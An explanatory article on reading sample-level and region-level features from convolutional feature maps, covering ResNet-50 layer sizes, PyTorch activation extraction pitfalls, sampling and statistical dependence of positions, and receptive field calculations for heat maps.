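# Sample-level and region-level features from convolutional feature maps in the interpretability of image classifiers

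## What are sample-level and region-level features?

A convolutional neural network classifies an image by passing it through a stack of layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new grid of numbers. Researchers study these grids, called feature maps, to find out what the network has learned. A *sample-level feature* is one vector (an ordered list of numbers) that describes a whole input image at a chosen layer. A *region-level feature*, or region descriptor, is a vector that describes only part of the image. For a photograph of a car on grass, an analyst can use the sample-level feature to find other photographs that the network represents in a similar way, and region-level features to check whether the network represents the wheel and the grass differently.

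### From pixels to class scores

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and passes through a series of layers. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe a typical *layer* as a convolution with a set of filters, then a simple function that sets negative values to zero and, in some layers, a step that shrinks the grid. A filter is a small block of weights learned from labelled images during training. The network places the block over one patch of its input, multiplies each weight by the number underneath and adds the products to get a single value. It then shifts the block and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole input. The weights stay the same throughout, so a filter that gives a high value for a vertical edge in the top left corner also does so for the same edge at the bottom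 right.

The *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), max(*x*, 0), replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

Each filter produces one grid of values, *H* cells high and *W* cells wide. The grids of all the filters in a layer, stacked together, form that layer's feature map for the image. The map has *C* *channels*, one per filter, and each channel has one value at every *position*, or cell of the grid. The *C* values at a single position make up its *position vector*. Papers often use "unit", "neuron" or "filter" loosely to mean a channel, and Zeiler and Fergus use "feature map" for the grid of one channel.

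*Pooling* combines the values at several positions into one, usually by taking their average or maximum. Pooling over small neighbourhoods shrinks the grid partway through the network. Many classifiers also pool over the entire grid at the end, which leaves one number per channel and discards all information about position. For each class, a final linear layer then multiplies these numbers by a set of weights and adds up the results, plus a constant. The sum is the class's score, called a *logit*. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that the outputs add up to one.

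### Slicing one feature map

A map small enough to work out by hand makes the choices easier to see. Suppose a layer has a 2 × 2 grid and two channels, and for some image it produces these four position vectors:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | (4, 0) | (2, 1) |
| **Bottom** | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |

Suppose also that the first channel responds to round shapes and the second to grass. The picture might be a ball above a lawn.

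*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article in the online journal Distill, describes the feature map as a cube of numbers, with two axes for position and a third for channel. An analyst can slice the cube by channel or by position. A slice by channel shows where a pattern occurs, and analysts often lay it over the image as a heatmap. For example, the slice for round shapes is 4, 2, 0, 0 and the slice for grass is 0, 1, 1, 2, reading left to right and top to bottom. A slice by position is a vector that shows what the network has detected in one place. At the second position, the vector is (2, 1), a moderate response to something round and a weak one to grass.

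The analyst can also keep the whole map and write it out as one long vector, (4, 0, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0, 2). Flattening loses no information, so it suits checking whether two images match in both content and layout. It is poorly suited to checking whether they contain the same things, because moving the ball to the bottom right changes the vector greatly. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski, 2022) treats location as a confounder for this reason, since an animal is still an animal in either half of a picture, and offers pooling as a way to remove the effect of location.

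Average pooling turns the toy map into (1.5, 1), which measures how much of each pattern the image contains overall. Maximum pooling gives (4, 2), the strength of each pattern at its strongest position. An image with (1.5, 1) at all four positions, and no clear ball anywhere, would have the same average-pooled vector as the toy map. If the classifier's last layer gave the class "ball" a weight of 2 for round shapes and −1 for grass, with no constant, both images would get the logit 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 = 2, so the classifier could not tell them apart.

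The flattened vector and the pooled vectors are sample-level features. A single position vector is the smallest region-level feature, and an analyst can build larger ones by pooling over some positions. For example, the average over the top row, (3, 0.5), describes the upper half of the map.

### The sizes in ResNet-50

Real maps are much larger. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet classifiers. The 50-layer version, ResNet-50, is still often used for this kind of analysis. Its first layer moves 64 filters of 7 × 7 pixels across a 224 × 224 pixel image in steps of two pixels, which produces a 112 × 112 grid. A max-pooling step then reduces the grid to 56 × 56. The remaining convolutional layers are grouped into four stages.

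| Stage | Feature map (*H* × *W* × *C*) | Positions | Values when flattened | Pixels between neighbouring positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 × 56 × 256 | 3,136 | 802,816 | 4 |
| 2 | 28 × 28 × 512 | 784 | 401,408 | 8 |
| 3 | 14 × 14 × 1024 | 196 | 200,704 | 16 |
| 4 | 7 × 7 × 2048 | 49 | 100,352 | 32 |

From one stage to the next, the grid halves in height and width while the number of channels doubles, so later stages have fewer positions, each with a longer vector. After stage 4, the network averages its 49 position vectors into one vector of 2,048 numbers, and a linear layer turns that vector into 1,000 logits, one for each class in the ImageNet benchmark. Each stage consists of small blocks of layers. The network adds each block's input to its output and then applies the ReLU, so the values at the end of a stage are zero or positive, as in the toy map.

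The table also shows why nobody examines the cells one at a time. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* abandons single cells because tens of thousands are too many for a person to inspect, and even the last stage of ResNet-50 has a hundred thousand. In the final column, neighbouring positions in stage 4 are 32 pixels apart, but each position vector can depend on a far larger area of the image, called its receptive field.

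The description above applies to convolutional networks. A vision transformer also has a grid of vectors, called tokens, one for each image patch, and *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) treats them as position vectors. But self-attention mixes information from distant patches into each token from the early layers on, so a token's position on the grid indicates much less reliably which part of the image it describes.

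### Why analysts moved from channels to vectors

The first studies of this kind looked at one unit at a time. Zeiler and Fergus found the nine strongest responses to each channel across a set of validation images and displayed the image patches responsible. In one case the patches seemed to have nothing in common until a projection back to the pixels highlighted the grass in their backgrounds. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, treated single units as object detectors, computing a unit's response to about 10 million candidate regions and inspecting the regions that scored highest. Vectors became prominent a few years later. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* visualised the whole vector at each position. *Activation Atlas* later collected one position vector from each of a million images, choosing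 the position at random, to chart what a layer can represent. Kim and colleagues now use the position vector, which they call the pointwise feature vector, as their basic unit of analysis.

The early displays already showed one reason for the move. One of the units that Girshick and colleagues displayed responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots. Researchers call such a unit *polysemantic*. A stock example, given in AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, is a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A high value in such a channel does not show which of these patterns is in the picture, but the other channels at the same position may. The toy map has a similar ambiguity, since its second channel has the value 1 at both the top right and the bottom left. That channel alone cannot distinguish the two positions, but the vectors (2, 1) and (0, 1) can.

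The other reason is that a concept may be spread over many channels. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argue in *Net2Vec* that at least some concepts must correspond to combinations of channels, because a layer usually has far fewer channels than there are concepts a network may need to interpret a complicated scene. They tested this mainly on AlexNet, an older classifier with fewer layers, using images labelled for colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For each concept, they learned a weight for every channel in a layer, so that the weighted sum predicted whether the concept was present in the image. A second task was to outline the concept. On average, the weighted combinations did better than the best single channel at both tasks, and for some colours they did up to four times as well.

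Fong and Vedaldi also kept only the channels with the largest weights, retrained and measured performance. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which has 256 channels, accuracy at predicting whether a concept was present levelled off by about 50 channels for most categories, though scenes needed only about 15. For outlining, the best results came with 8 channels for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. The number of channels needed therefore depends on the task as well as the concept. These weights were learned for Fong and Vedaldi's tasks, and the network's own later layers may combine the channels differently.

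In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) picked random directions in a layer's activation space, each a random mixture of units, and found the images with the largest values along each direction. They found that these images looked as closely related as the ones they got from single units, and concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole and that individual units have no special status.

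That conclusion has not held up well. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) randomly rotated the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, replacing every channel with a mixture of all of them without losing information. They counted how many distinct concepts had a matching channel before and after. A channel matched a concept if its strongest responses overlapped the labelled area by more than a fairly lenient threshold. The rotation cut the count by 80%, making the features much harder to interpret, but it barely affected classification. After they retrained the upper layers, the network reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotation and 51.9% without it. Zhou and colleagues also noticed that the top images for a random mixture could look perfectly consistent even when the match over the full dataset was poor, as happened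 with one apparent head detector. That probably explains much of what Szegedy and colleagues saw, since they judged by the top images.

The two later findings are compatible. A single channel usually detects a named concept better than a random mixture of channels does, but usually worse than a mixture with weights learned for that concept. Single channels are therefore still worth interpreting, and *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) argues that they show how a scene classifier breaks scene recognition into visual concepts. The evidence supports treating the channels together as a vector, without assuming that every direction in the space is meaningful.

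Vectors do not remove the ambiguity by themselves. In *HINT*, Wang, Lee and Qi (2022) trained classifiers for named concepts on position vectors from VGG-19, another convolutional network, and their bird classifier responded to car wheels. They attributed this to channels that birds and cars share. A related idea, *superposition*, is that a network represents more patterns than it has channels by giving them directions that are not at right angles to one another. The toy layer's two channels allow only two perpendicular directions, so a third pattern's direction would overlap with at least one of the others, and a reading along it would also pick up some of the overlapping pattern. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, are one attempt to separate such patterns.

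It is therefore best to treat the vector as a working hypothesis about where the meaning is, and there are reasons to doubt that its direction fully captures that meaning. On the simplest version of the hypothesis, the direction of a position vector gives the pattern and its length gives the strength. The vectors at the bottom two positions of the toy map, (0, 1) and (0, 2), would then stand for the same pattern, grass, at two strengths. However, *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that because networks are nonlinear, scaling up the activations in one layer can switch units in later layers on or off. Suppose the next layer computes max(*x* − 1.5, 0) from the grass channel. It outputs 0 for the first position and 0.5 for the second, so only the second patch of grass affects the rest of the network through that unit.

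## How are activations read from a chosen layer?

A classifier normally returns only its logits and does not keep the feature maps it computed along the way. To study them, an analyst has to capture them while the network is running. Researchers commonly do this in PyTorch, an open-source library for building neural networks, together with torchvision, its companion library of image models. The procedure takes only a few lines of code, but it is easy to get plausible values that are not the activations the analyst meant to capture.

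### From image file to saved vector

The analyst first loads the trained network and switches it to evaluation mode with `model.eval()`. This matters for ResNet-50 because each of its convolutions feeds into *batch normalisation*, which rescales every channel using a mean and a variance. In training mode, the network computes these from the current batch, so an image's features would depend on the other images in the batch. The network uses fixed values stored during training when it is in evaluation mode.

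The images then need the preprocessing that matches the network's weights. For ResNet-50, torchvision resizes the image, crops it to the central 224 × 224 pixels and standardises each colour channel. Since version 0.13, torchvision has let users choose between two sets of ResNet-50 weights, one with the shorter side resized to 256 pixels and the other to 232, so the name "ResNet-50" doesn't fully identify a model. Grid positions refer to the cropped image, not the original file, so the crop also matters when the analyst maps them back to the picture.

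An analyst can read the feature map with a *forward hook*, a function that PyTorch runs each time a chosen module (a named component of the network) has computed its output. The hook receives that output and can save it. According to PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, any value that a hook returns replaces the module's output, so a hook meant only for reading should return nothing. `register_module_forward_hook` attaches a hook to every module at once and is intended only for debugging and profiling. For feature extraction, the analyst instead attaches a hook to a single module with `register_forward_hook` and removes it afterwards.

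The alternative is torchvision's `create_feature_extractor`, which traces the network's operations into a graph, turns the requested steps into outputs and deletes whatever those steps don't need. PyTorch's *Feature Extraction in TorchVision using Torch FX* (2021) compares this method with hooks. Hooks reach only the outputs of modules, and the network still runs to the end, which wastes computation if the analyst wants an early layer. The extractor can return the result of any operation and stops once it has computed the requested outputs, but it can't handle networks whose sequence of operations depends on the input. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.feature_extraction*, the network is traced once in training mode and once in evaluation mode, and the extractor switches between the two graphs, so the analyst should check that the extractor is in evaluation mode too.

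Toolboxes automate these steps for people who would rather not code them. Muttenthaler and Hebart (2021) built one, *THINGSvision*, mainly for cognitive scientists and neuroscientists with little programming experience. The toolbox loads a network and its matching image transformations, runs the images in batches (they suggest 32 at a time when speed is not a concern) and saves the activations of a chosen module.

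PyTorch returns the feature maps of a batch as a four-dimensional array, ordered by image, channel, row and column. Because channels come before positions, the analyst has to move the channel axis to the end before cutting the array into position vectors. For example, PyTorch would store the toy map from the previous section as 4, 2, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, with the whole first channel before the second. Cutting that list into pairs without moving the axis gives (4, 2), (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2) instead of (4, 0), (2, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 2). No error appears, because the result still has four vectors of two numbers.

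Each saved vector also needs a label with the image's identifier and the row and column it came from. Relying on file order instead is unsafe. Muttenthaler and Hebart point out that Windows, macOS and Ubuntu sort file names differently, so their toolbox writes a list of image names in the order of extraction.

Taylor and Kriegeskorte (2023) call saved arrays with the right shape but the wrong values "silent errors". Their extraction package, TorchLens, tests for them by re-running each operation on its saved inputs and comparing the result with the saved output. For the last stage of ResNet-50, an analyst can run a similar check by averaging the 49 saved vectors, applying the final linear layer and comparing the result with the logits from an ordinary run. The two should agree up to rounding.

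### Before or after ReLU and the residual addition

"Stage 4 of ResNet-50" could mean several arrays. The stage has three blocks, each ending with a convolution and batch normalisation, then the addition of the block's input (the residual addition), then a ReLU. Torchvision calls the stage `layer4` and numbers its blocks from zero, so the candidates in the last block are `layer4.2.bn3`, `layer4.2.add` and `layer4.2.relu_2`. The addition has its own name in PyTorch's *Feature extraction for model inspection*, so the extractor can return its output, but a hook can't be attached to it because it isn't a module. Requesting `layer4` returns the output of the last step, `layer4.2.relu_2`, according to PyTorch's documentation, and the classifier then averages this map.

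Suppose that at one position, in two channels, a residual block's input is (1, 2) and its convolutions and batch normalisation produce (−3, 0.5). The sum is (−2, 2.5), which the ReLU changes to (0, 2.5). The vector (−3, 0.5) shows that the block mainly suppressed the first channel, so activations read before the addition are the natural choice for studying what a block contributes. The rest of the network receives (0, 2.5), so activations read after the ReLU are the natural choice for explaining a prediction, although a zero there doesn't distinguish a suppressed channel from one that never responded.

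Reading activations before or after the ReLU also affects later analysis. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) learned concept directions from ResNet-50 activations at both points. The weights in the directions learned from pre-ReLU activations roughly followed a normal distribution, while those learned from post-ReLU activations followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. A method that assumes one of these distributions may therefore suit one side of the ReLU better than the other.

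Later steps in the network can also overwrite the values a hook has saved. Many networks save memory by applying the ReLU *in place*, which writes the new values over the old ones, so a hook that stores only a reference to its output ends up with the new values. In a thread on PyTorch's forum, *Inconsistencies in getting intermediate layer outputs*, a user wanted the output of a batch normalisation step in ResNet but had attached the hook to a different module. According to the reply, moving the hook to the right module is not enough, because the code saves only a reference, and the residual addition and the ReLU then overwrite the values. In the example above, the hook would have saved (−3, 0.5), and the analyst would later have found (0, 2.5). Saving a copy with `output.detach().clone()` prevents this. In another thread, *Pretrained VGG*, a user solved the same problem by replacing the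 in-place ReLUs with ordinary ones. If a saved batch normalisation output contains no negative values, it has probably been overwritten.

When the analyst requests only the earlier step, the extractor avoids the problem by deleting the later steps. The problem can return if the analyst requests both `layer4.2.add` and `layer4.2.relu_2`, because the in-place ReLU then stays in the graph.

Each block in ResNet-50 uses a single ReLU module three times, so a hook on that module runs three times per image. If the hook saves its output under a fixed name, only the last result is kept.

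### Input resolution and vector length

ResNet-50 can accept a 448 × 448 input because convolutions work on images of almost any size and the network averages over its final grid, however large it is. Stage 4 then has 14 × 14 positions instead of 7 × 7, but neighbouring positions are still 32 input pixels apart. If the analyst has enlarged the original picture, a wheel now covers twice as many pixels in each direction, and the filters respond to it as a larger wheel. Vectors from the two resolutions are therefore not interchangeable. The network may also classify less accurately at a size far from the one used in training.

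Many analyses also divide each vector by its length, so that only its direction remains, or compare vectors by their *cosine similarity*, which ignores length. This can change which vectors count as neighbours. In the toy map, the nearest vector to the mixed position (2, 1) by ordinary distance is the grass vector (0, 1), which is 2 away, while the ball vector (4, 0) is about 2.24 away. By cosine similarity, the ball vector is closer, with a similarity of 0.89 compared with 0.45 for the grass vector.

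Kim and colleagues use cosine similarity to measure how well a layer's vectors match a concept, to avoid distortion from differences in activation scale. They then weight each position by how strongly the concept is present there, which restores some of the information about strength. Later layers can be sensitive to a vector's length, as the earlier example of the two patches of grass showed, so it is worth saving each vector's original length with the normalised version, which adds one number per vector.

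### Choosing a layer

The choice of layer depends first on the kind of pattern under study. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues were looking for concepts such as dogs, cars and buildings, so they read activations from the first block of ResNet-50's last stage, because information about whole objects tends to concentrate late in the network. For colours, textures or small patterns, an earlier stage is usually a better place to start, partly because its grid is finer.

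Reading activations from only one layer can still mislead. Kim and colleagues traced concepts through six blocks of ResNet-50, from the end of stage 1 to the end of stage 4. For images of the house finch, a bird with red plumage, they found that a "red" concept in a lower layer mattered a great deal to the classification and contributed to concepts such as "bird chest" in higher layers. An analysis of the last stage alone would find the "bird chest" concept but could easily miss the "red" concept that contributes to it.

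Which method looks better can depend on the layer. Kim and colleagues compared ways of rebuilding position vectors from a limited set of learned concept vectors. In the second block of stage 1, a form of *k*-means clustering had a relative error of 0.37, while a sparse autoencoder had an error of 1.90, which is worse than guessing zero for every value. In the last block of stage 4, the autoencoder did slightly better, with an error of 0.48 against 0.51 for clustering.

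In a demonstration, Muttenthaler and Hebart compared seven networks with human similarity judgements and brain scans. They used only the penultimate layer of each network, and they too caution that earlier layers might have given different results.

It is sensible to compare at least one layer from each stage and report the results for all of them. Probes for a concept can do well at one layer and badly at another, so reporting only the best layer makes a result look stronger than it is. If the analysis needs a single layer, the analyst should choose it using one set of images and test it on another.

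### How much space the features take

The ImageNet training set has 1,281,167 images. At stage 4, ResNet-50 produces 7 × 7 × 2048 = 100,352 values for each image, and a 16-bit number takes two bytes, so saving every position takes

1,281,167 × 100,352 × 2 ≈ 257 billion bytes, or 257 GB.

Average pooling leaves 2,048 values per image, and the total falls to about 5.2 GB. The same sum for the other stages gives:

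| Stage | Position vectors | All positions | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 billion | 2,057 GB | 0.7 GB |
| 2 | 1.0 billion | 1,029 GB | 1.3 GB |
| 3 | 251 million | 514 GB | 2.6 GB |
| 4 | 63 million | 257 GB | 5.2 GB |

From each stage to the next, the full maps halve in size and the pooled vectors double. Using 32-bit numbers would double every figure in both columns. A large disk can hold the full stage 4 maps, but clustering their 63 million vectors of 2,048 numbers takes a lot of computation, and stage 1 has 64 times as many vectors. Most region-level studies work with a sample.

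### Which positions to keep

The simplest scheme, which *Activation Atlas* used, draws one grid position per image uniformly at random. The sample reflects how often each pattern occurs in the layer, so much of it may come from sky, grass and blank wall.

To avoid filling their sample with background, Kim and colleagues drew one position per image, with probability proportional to the position's contribution to the logits. They collected 50,000 vectors per layer, which take up about 0.2 GB at stage 4. The contributions come from an attribution method, so any errors in that method affect the sample.

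In the toy map, with the earlier weights for the class "ball" (2 for round shapes and −1 for grass), the four positions contribute 2, 0.75, −0.25 and −0.5 to the logit of 2. Uniform sampling gives each position a 25% chance. Probabilities can't be negative. If the analyst samples by contribution and sets the two negative values to zero, the chances become 73%, 27%, 0% and 0%. The positions that contain only grass are then never sampled, even though they lowered the logit.

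Weighted sampling therefore leaves out much of what the layer represents but the classifier doesn't use for the prediction. Depending on how the analyst handles negative values, it may also leave out evidence against the class. It keeps background that the classifier relies on, such as grass used to recognise cows, because those positions have large contributions. This helps the analyst find shortcuts. But the analyst can't tell from the sample alone how common a pattern is in the layer. If they save each position's sampling probability, they can partly correct for this by giving more weight to positions that were unlikely to be drawn, but they can't recover positions that had no chance of selection.

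Kim and colleagues' scheme makes good use of a small sample when the goal is to catalogue what drives the predictions, but uniform sampling is safer for cataloguing everything the layer represents.

### Why positions from one image are not independent

Both schemes take one position per image. Many analyses instead keep all 49, which is convenient for comparing regions within an image, but they then have less independent data than the number of vectors suggests. Positions in one image share the same scene, lighting and camera, a large object covers several of them, and neighbouring vectors depend on overlapping areas of the image.

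Survey statisticians meet the same problem when they interview several people from each household. Suppose an analyst measures one number at each position, such as the activation of one channel, with variance σ² and the same correlation ρ between any two positions in an image. The average over *m* positions then has variance

σ² × (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) / *m*,

whereas *m* independent values would give σ² / *m*. The correlation thus inflates the variance by the factor 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, and dividing the number of vectors by this factor gives the *effective number*, the number of independent vectors that would estimate the average equally well.

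Fifty images give 50 × 49 = 2,450 vectors at stage 4. With an assumed correlation of 0.5, the effective number is

2,450 / (1 + 48 × 0.5) = 98.

Treating the 2,450 vectors as independent makes the calculated standard error five times too small, because the factor is 25 and the standard error depends on its square root. A finer grid hardly helps. Stage 1 would supply 156,800 vectors from the same 50 images, but at the same correlation the effective number would rise only from 98 to about 100. Taking one position from each of 2,450 unrelated images would need the same storage as the original sample and give an effective number of 2,450.

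The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration. A single value is a simplification, because the real correlation varies with the layer and the channel and is usually higher between nearby positions than between distant ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the effective number would be about 422, still far below 2,450.

The same dependence can make test results misleading. If an analyst shuffles all the vectors and puts 80% in the training set, almost every test vector will have neighbours from the same image in the training set. A model can then score well by recognising a particular lawn, without having learned anything general about grass. The analyst should therefore assign whole images to the training or test set, and keep near-duplicate photographs together. The *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data with replacement, should also draw whole images, each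 with all of its saved positions.

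## Which part of the image does one position describe?

Analysts who draw heat maps usually treat the grid as tiles laid over the image. In stage 4 of ResNet-50, each position's tile is 32 × 32 pixels, but the position's receptive field, which the architecture determines, extends far beyond that tile. How much each pixel in the field matters depends on the learned weights and the image.

### The size and location of the receptive field

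Rows and columns follow the same arithmetic, so one dimension is enough to work it out. Suppose layer *l* has filters *k*ₗ values wide, moves them in steps of *s*ₗ (its *stride*) and adds *p*ₗ zeros before the first value (its *padding*). If a field is *r* values wide at the output of a layer, those *r* values come from *r* placements of the filter, each *s* further along than the last. Together the placements cover *s* × (*r* − 1) + *k* values of the layer's input. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, repeat this step from the chosen layer down to the image and arrive at

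*r* = 1 + Σₗ (*k*ₗ − 1) × *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₗ₋₁.

A layer with kernel width *k* widens the receptive field by *k* − 1 steps of its input grid. Multiplying *k* − 1 by the strides of all earlier layers gives the increase in pixels. A ReLU or a 1 × 1 convolution has *k* = 1, so it doesn't widen the receptive field, and neither does batch normalisation in evaluation mode.

The location of the field follows from the padding. Let *S* be the product of all the strides, and let *P* be the total padding in image pixels, Σₗ *p*ₗ × *s*₁ × … × *s*ₗ₋₁. For position *u*, with positions and pixels both counted from zero,

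left edge = *S* × *u* − *P*,

centre = *S* × *u* − *P* + (*r* − 1) / 2.

If every layer has an odd filter width and padding of (*k* − 1) / 2, the last two terms of the second formula cancel, and the centres lie at 0, *S*, 2*S* and so on.

As a check, suppose the toy map's 2 × 2 grid came from an 8 × 8 image through two 3 × 3 convolutions, each with stride 2 and padding 1. The field is 1 + 2 + 2 × 2 = 7 pixels wide, *S* is 4 and *P* is 1 + 2 = 3. Fields in the left column of the grid run from pixel −3 to pixel 3, centred at 0, and those in the right column run from 1 to 7, centred at 4. Negative pixels are padding, so the top-left vector, (4, 0), depends on only 4 × 4 real pixels, while the bottom-right vector, (0, 2), depends on 7 × 7 of the 8 × 8 pixels.

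Terminology varies between papers. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (Le and Borji, 2017) derives the same formula for the size but calls the result the "effective receptive field", a name that usually refers to the smaller region described below.

### Residual branches

A residual block adds the outputs of two branches, so the field of the sum includes the fields of both. Araujo and colleagues call a network *aligned* if all its branches give each position the same centre. This requires the branches to have the same total stride and the same value of (*r* − 1) / 2 − *P*.

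Receptive fields can be misaligned in a small network that adds the outputs of two branches. In one example, the first branch has a filter of width 5 with stride 2 and a left padding of 2, so its receptive fields are centred at input positions 0, 2 and 4. The second has two successive filters of width 3 with stride 1 and no padding, so its receptive fields are centred at 2, 3 and 4. After the addition, the second output depends on six input values and the third on five, so the network has no single receptive field size.

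ResNet-50 avoids this problem. Where a block halves the grid, its main branch uses a 3 × 3 convolution with stride 2 and padding 1, and its shortcut uses a 1 × 1 convolution with stride 2 and no padding. Both are centred on input positions 0, 2, 4 and so on. When the branches are aligned, the receptive field of their sum is the larger of their two fields, so the calculation can ignore the shortcuts.

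### The fields of ResNet-50

For ResNet-50, Araujo and colleagues list a receptive field of 483 pixels, a stride of 32 and a padding of 239. These figures are for a TensorFlow version of the network and do not apply to the PyTorch version that many analysts use. The four stages have 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks, and each block has one 3 × 3 convolution. In torchvision's model, the first 3 × 3 convolution of stages 2, 3 and 4 also halves the grid, so it takes the previous stage's finer grid as input. The opening 7 × 7 convolution and 3 × 3 max-pooling step give a field of 1 + 6 + 2 × 2 = 11 pixels, and the stages add to it as follows.

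| Stage | Calculation | Receptive field | Positions whose field lies inside the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 + 3 × 2 × 4 | 35 | 2,209 of 3,136 |
| 2 | 35 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 2 × 8 | 91 | 289 of 784 |
| 3 | 91 + 2 × 8 + 5 × 2 × 16 | 267 | 0 of 196 |
| 4 | 267 + 2 × 16 + 2 × 2 × 32 | 427 | 0 of 49 |

The formula gives 483 pixels if each halving happens before the next stage's 3 × 3 convolutions instead of inside the first of them. This placement changes the field by 56 pixels, so it is best to compute the field for the exact model in use.

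In stage 4 of the PyTorch version, the padding *P* is 213. Fields in the first column of positions run from pixel −213 to pixel 213, so they miss only the last ten pixel columns of a 224-pixel image. Fields in the other six columns span the full width. The same holds for rows, so the fields of 36 of the 49 positions cover the whole image, and the other 13 miss only a ten-pixel strip along the right edge, the bottom edge or both. At this depth, the receptive field gives almost no information about location. It is still informative at stage 1, where a 35-pixel field covers about 2% of the image.

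### The half-cell offset in heat maps

To lay a 7 × 7 heat map over a 224 × 224 photograph, the analyst enlarges the map to the photograph's size, usually by bilinear interpolation. The ordinary form of this interpolation treats each cell as a tile. Along each axis, cell *u* (counting from 0) covers pixels 32*u* to 32*u* + 31, so its value goes at the tile's center, 32*u* + 15.5. The first three centers are at 15.5, 47.5 and 79.5.

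The receptive fields are centred on pixels 0, 32, 64 and so on, because the padding in the PyTorch version is symmetric. Evidence centred on pixel 64 therefore appears at 79.5 on the heat map. The whole map is 15.5 pixels too far to the right and 15.5 pixels too low, or about 22 pixels off along the diagonal. For a stride of *S*, the offset is (*S* − 1) / 2, which gives 1.5 pixels for stage 1, 3.5 for stage 2 and 7.5 for stage 3.

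This shift matters more for small objects. A square 150 pixels wide shares 80% of its area with a copy shifted by 15.5 pixels horizontally and vertically, while a square 30 pixels wide shares only 23%. An analyst who scores heat maps by their overlap with small labelled objects could therefore give a good map a low score.

PyTorch's `align_corners=True` option does not solve the problem. It aligns the outermost cells with the outermost pixels and spaces the cells 37.2 pixels apart, so the error grows from zero at the left edge to 31 pixels at the right. A better remedy is to read the value for pixel *x* from grid coordinate *x* / 32 and repeat the last cell's value for pixels beyond the last centre, at 192. The correction depends on the implementation. With the TensorFlow figures, the centre formula puts the first centre at −239 + 241 = 2, so the offset is 13.5 pixels.

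Even a corrected map is only approximate, because the centre of the receptive field may not be the centre of influence. Learned filters can be lopsided. In the first row and column, nearly half of each field is padding, so all the image content lies to one side of the nominal centre, and ordinary upsampling may be more accurate there.

### The effective receptive field

Pixels within the receptive field differ greatly in their influence on a unit. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) define the *effective receptive field* as the region whose pixels have a non-negligible effect on the unit. They measure this effect by the partial derivative of the unit's value with respect to each pixel, which is the rate at which the value changes as the pixel changes. They set the gradient to 1 at the central position of the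 output and 0 everywhere else, then backpropagate it to the image. Because the derivatives depend on the image as well as the weights, they average them over many inputs.

The central pixels have more influence because more paths connect them to the unit. With three layers of 3-wide filters, the receptive field is seven pixels wide, and the pixels have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths to the output. If all the weights equal one, these counts are the derivatives of the output with respect to each pixel. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so the central pixel has 49 paths and each corner pixel has one.

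As layers accumulate, the counts approach a Gaussian curve, for the same reason that the total of many dice does. With *n* layers of equal weights and stride 1, the standard deviation of the curve is

√(*n* × (*k*² − 1) / 12).

With 3-wide filters, six layers give a standard deviation of 2 pixels in a receptive field 13 pixels wide, and 24 layers give 4 pixels in a field 49 pixels wide. Quadrupling the depth makes the receptive field almost four times as wide but only doubles the width of the effective field. The effective field grows with √*n*, where *n* is the number of layers, so its share of the receptive field shrinks with 1/√*n*.

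Equal weights are unrealistic, but Luo and colleagues show that the variance of the derivatives follows the same curve when the weights are random with a mean of zero. Adding ReLUs requires further independence assumptions that do not strictly hold, but the predictions are still reasonably accurate in practice. In artificial networks, the effective size grew roughly as *n* to the power 0.56, compared with the predicted 0.5, and its share of the receptive field shrank roughly as *n* to the power −0.43.

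Training can enlarge the effective receptive field. Luo and colleagues trained a residual network to label every pixel of street scenes. Its receptive field was 505 pixels wide, but its effective field had a diameter of about 100 pixels before training and nearly 150 afterwards. A second network, trained on images of 32 × 32 pixels, had a receptive field of 74 pixels, but its effective field did not fill the image even after training. Strides enlarge the effective field, while residual shortcuts shrink it. In ResNet-50, a path that takes every shortcut connects a stage 4 position to a patch only 11 pixels wide, which is the receptive field of the opening layers.

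A derivative describes how a unit responds to tiny changes in the image. Covering part of the image is a cruder test, but it comes closer to showing which parts of the image the unit depends on. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) took the images that most strongly activated each channel and covered part of each one with a random 11 × 11 pixel patch. They moved the patch in steps of three pixels, which produced about 5,000 copies of each image, and recorded how much the activation changed. They then shifted each image's map of changes to centre the position with the strongest response, and averaged the maps.

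In a network trained on scenes, the measured width was 17.8 pixels after the first pooling layer, close to the receptive field of 19 pixels. After the last pooling layer it was 72 pixels, with a receptive field of 195. A network with the same architecture trained on objects gave almost the same figures, which suggests that the gap between measured width and receptive field does not depend much on the task. But the method examines only each channel's strongest images, and covering one small patch will miss evidence that appears in two places, because either copy may be enough to keep the channel active.

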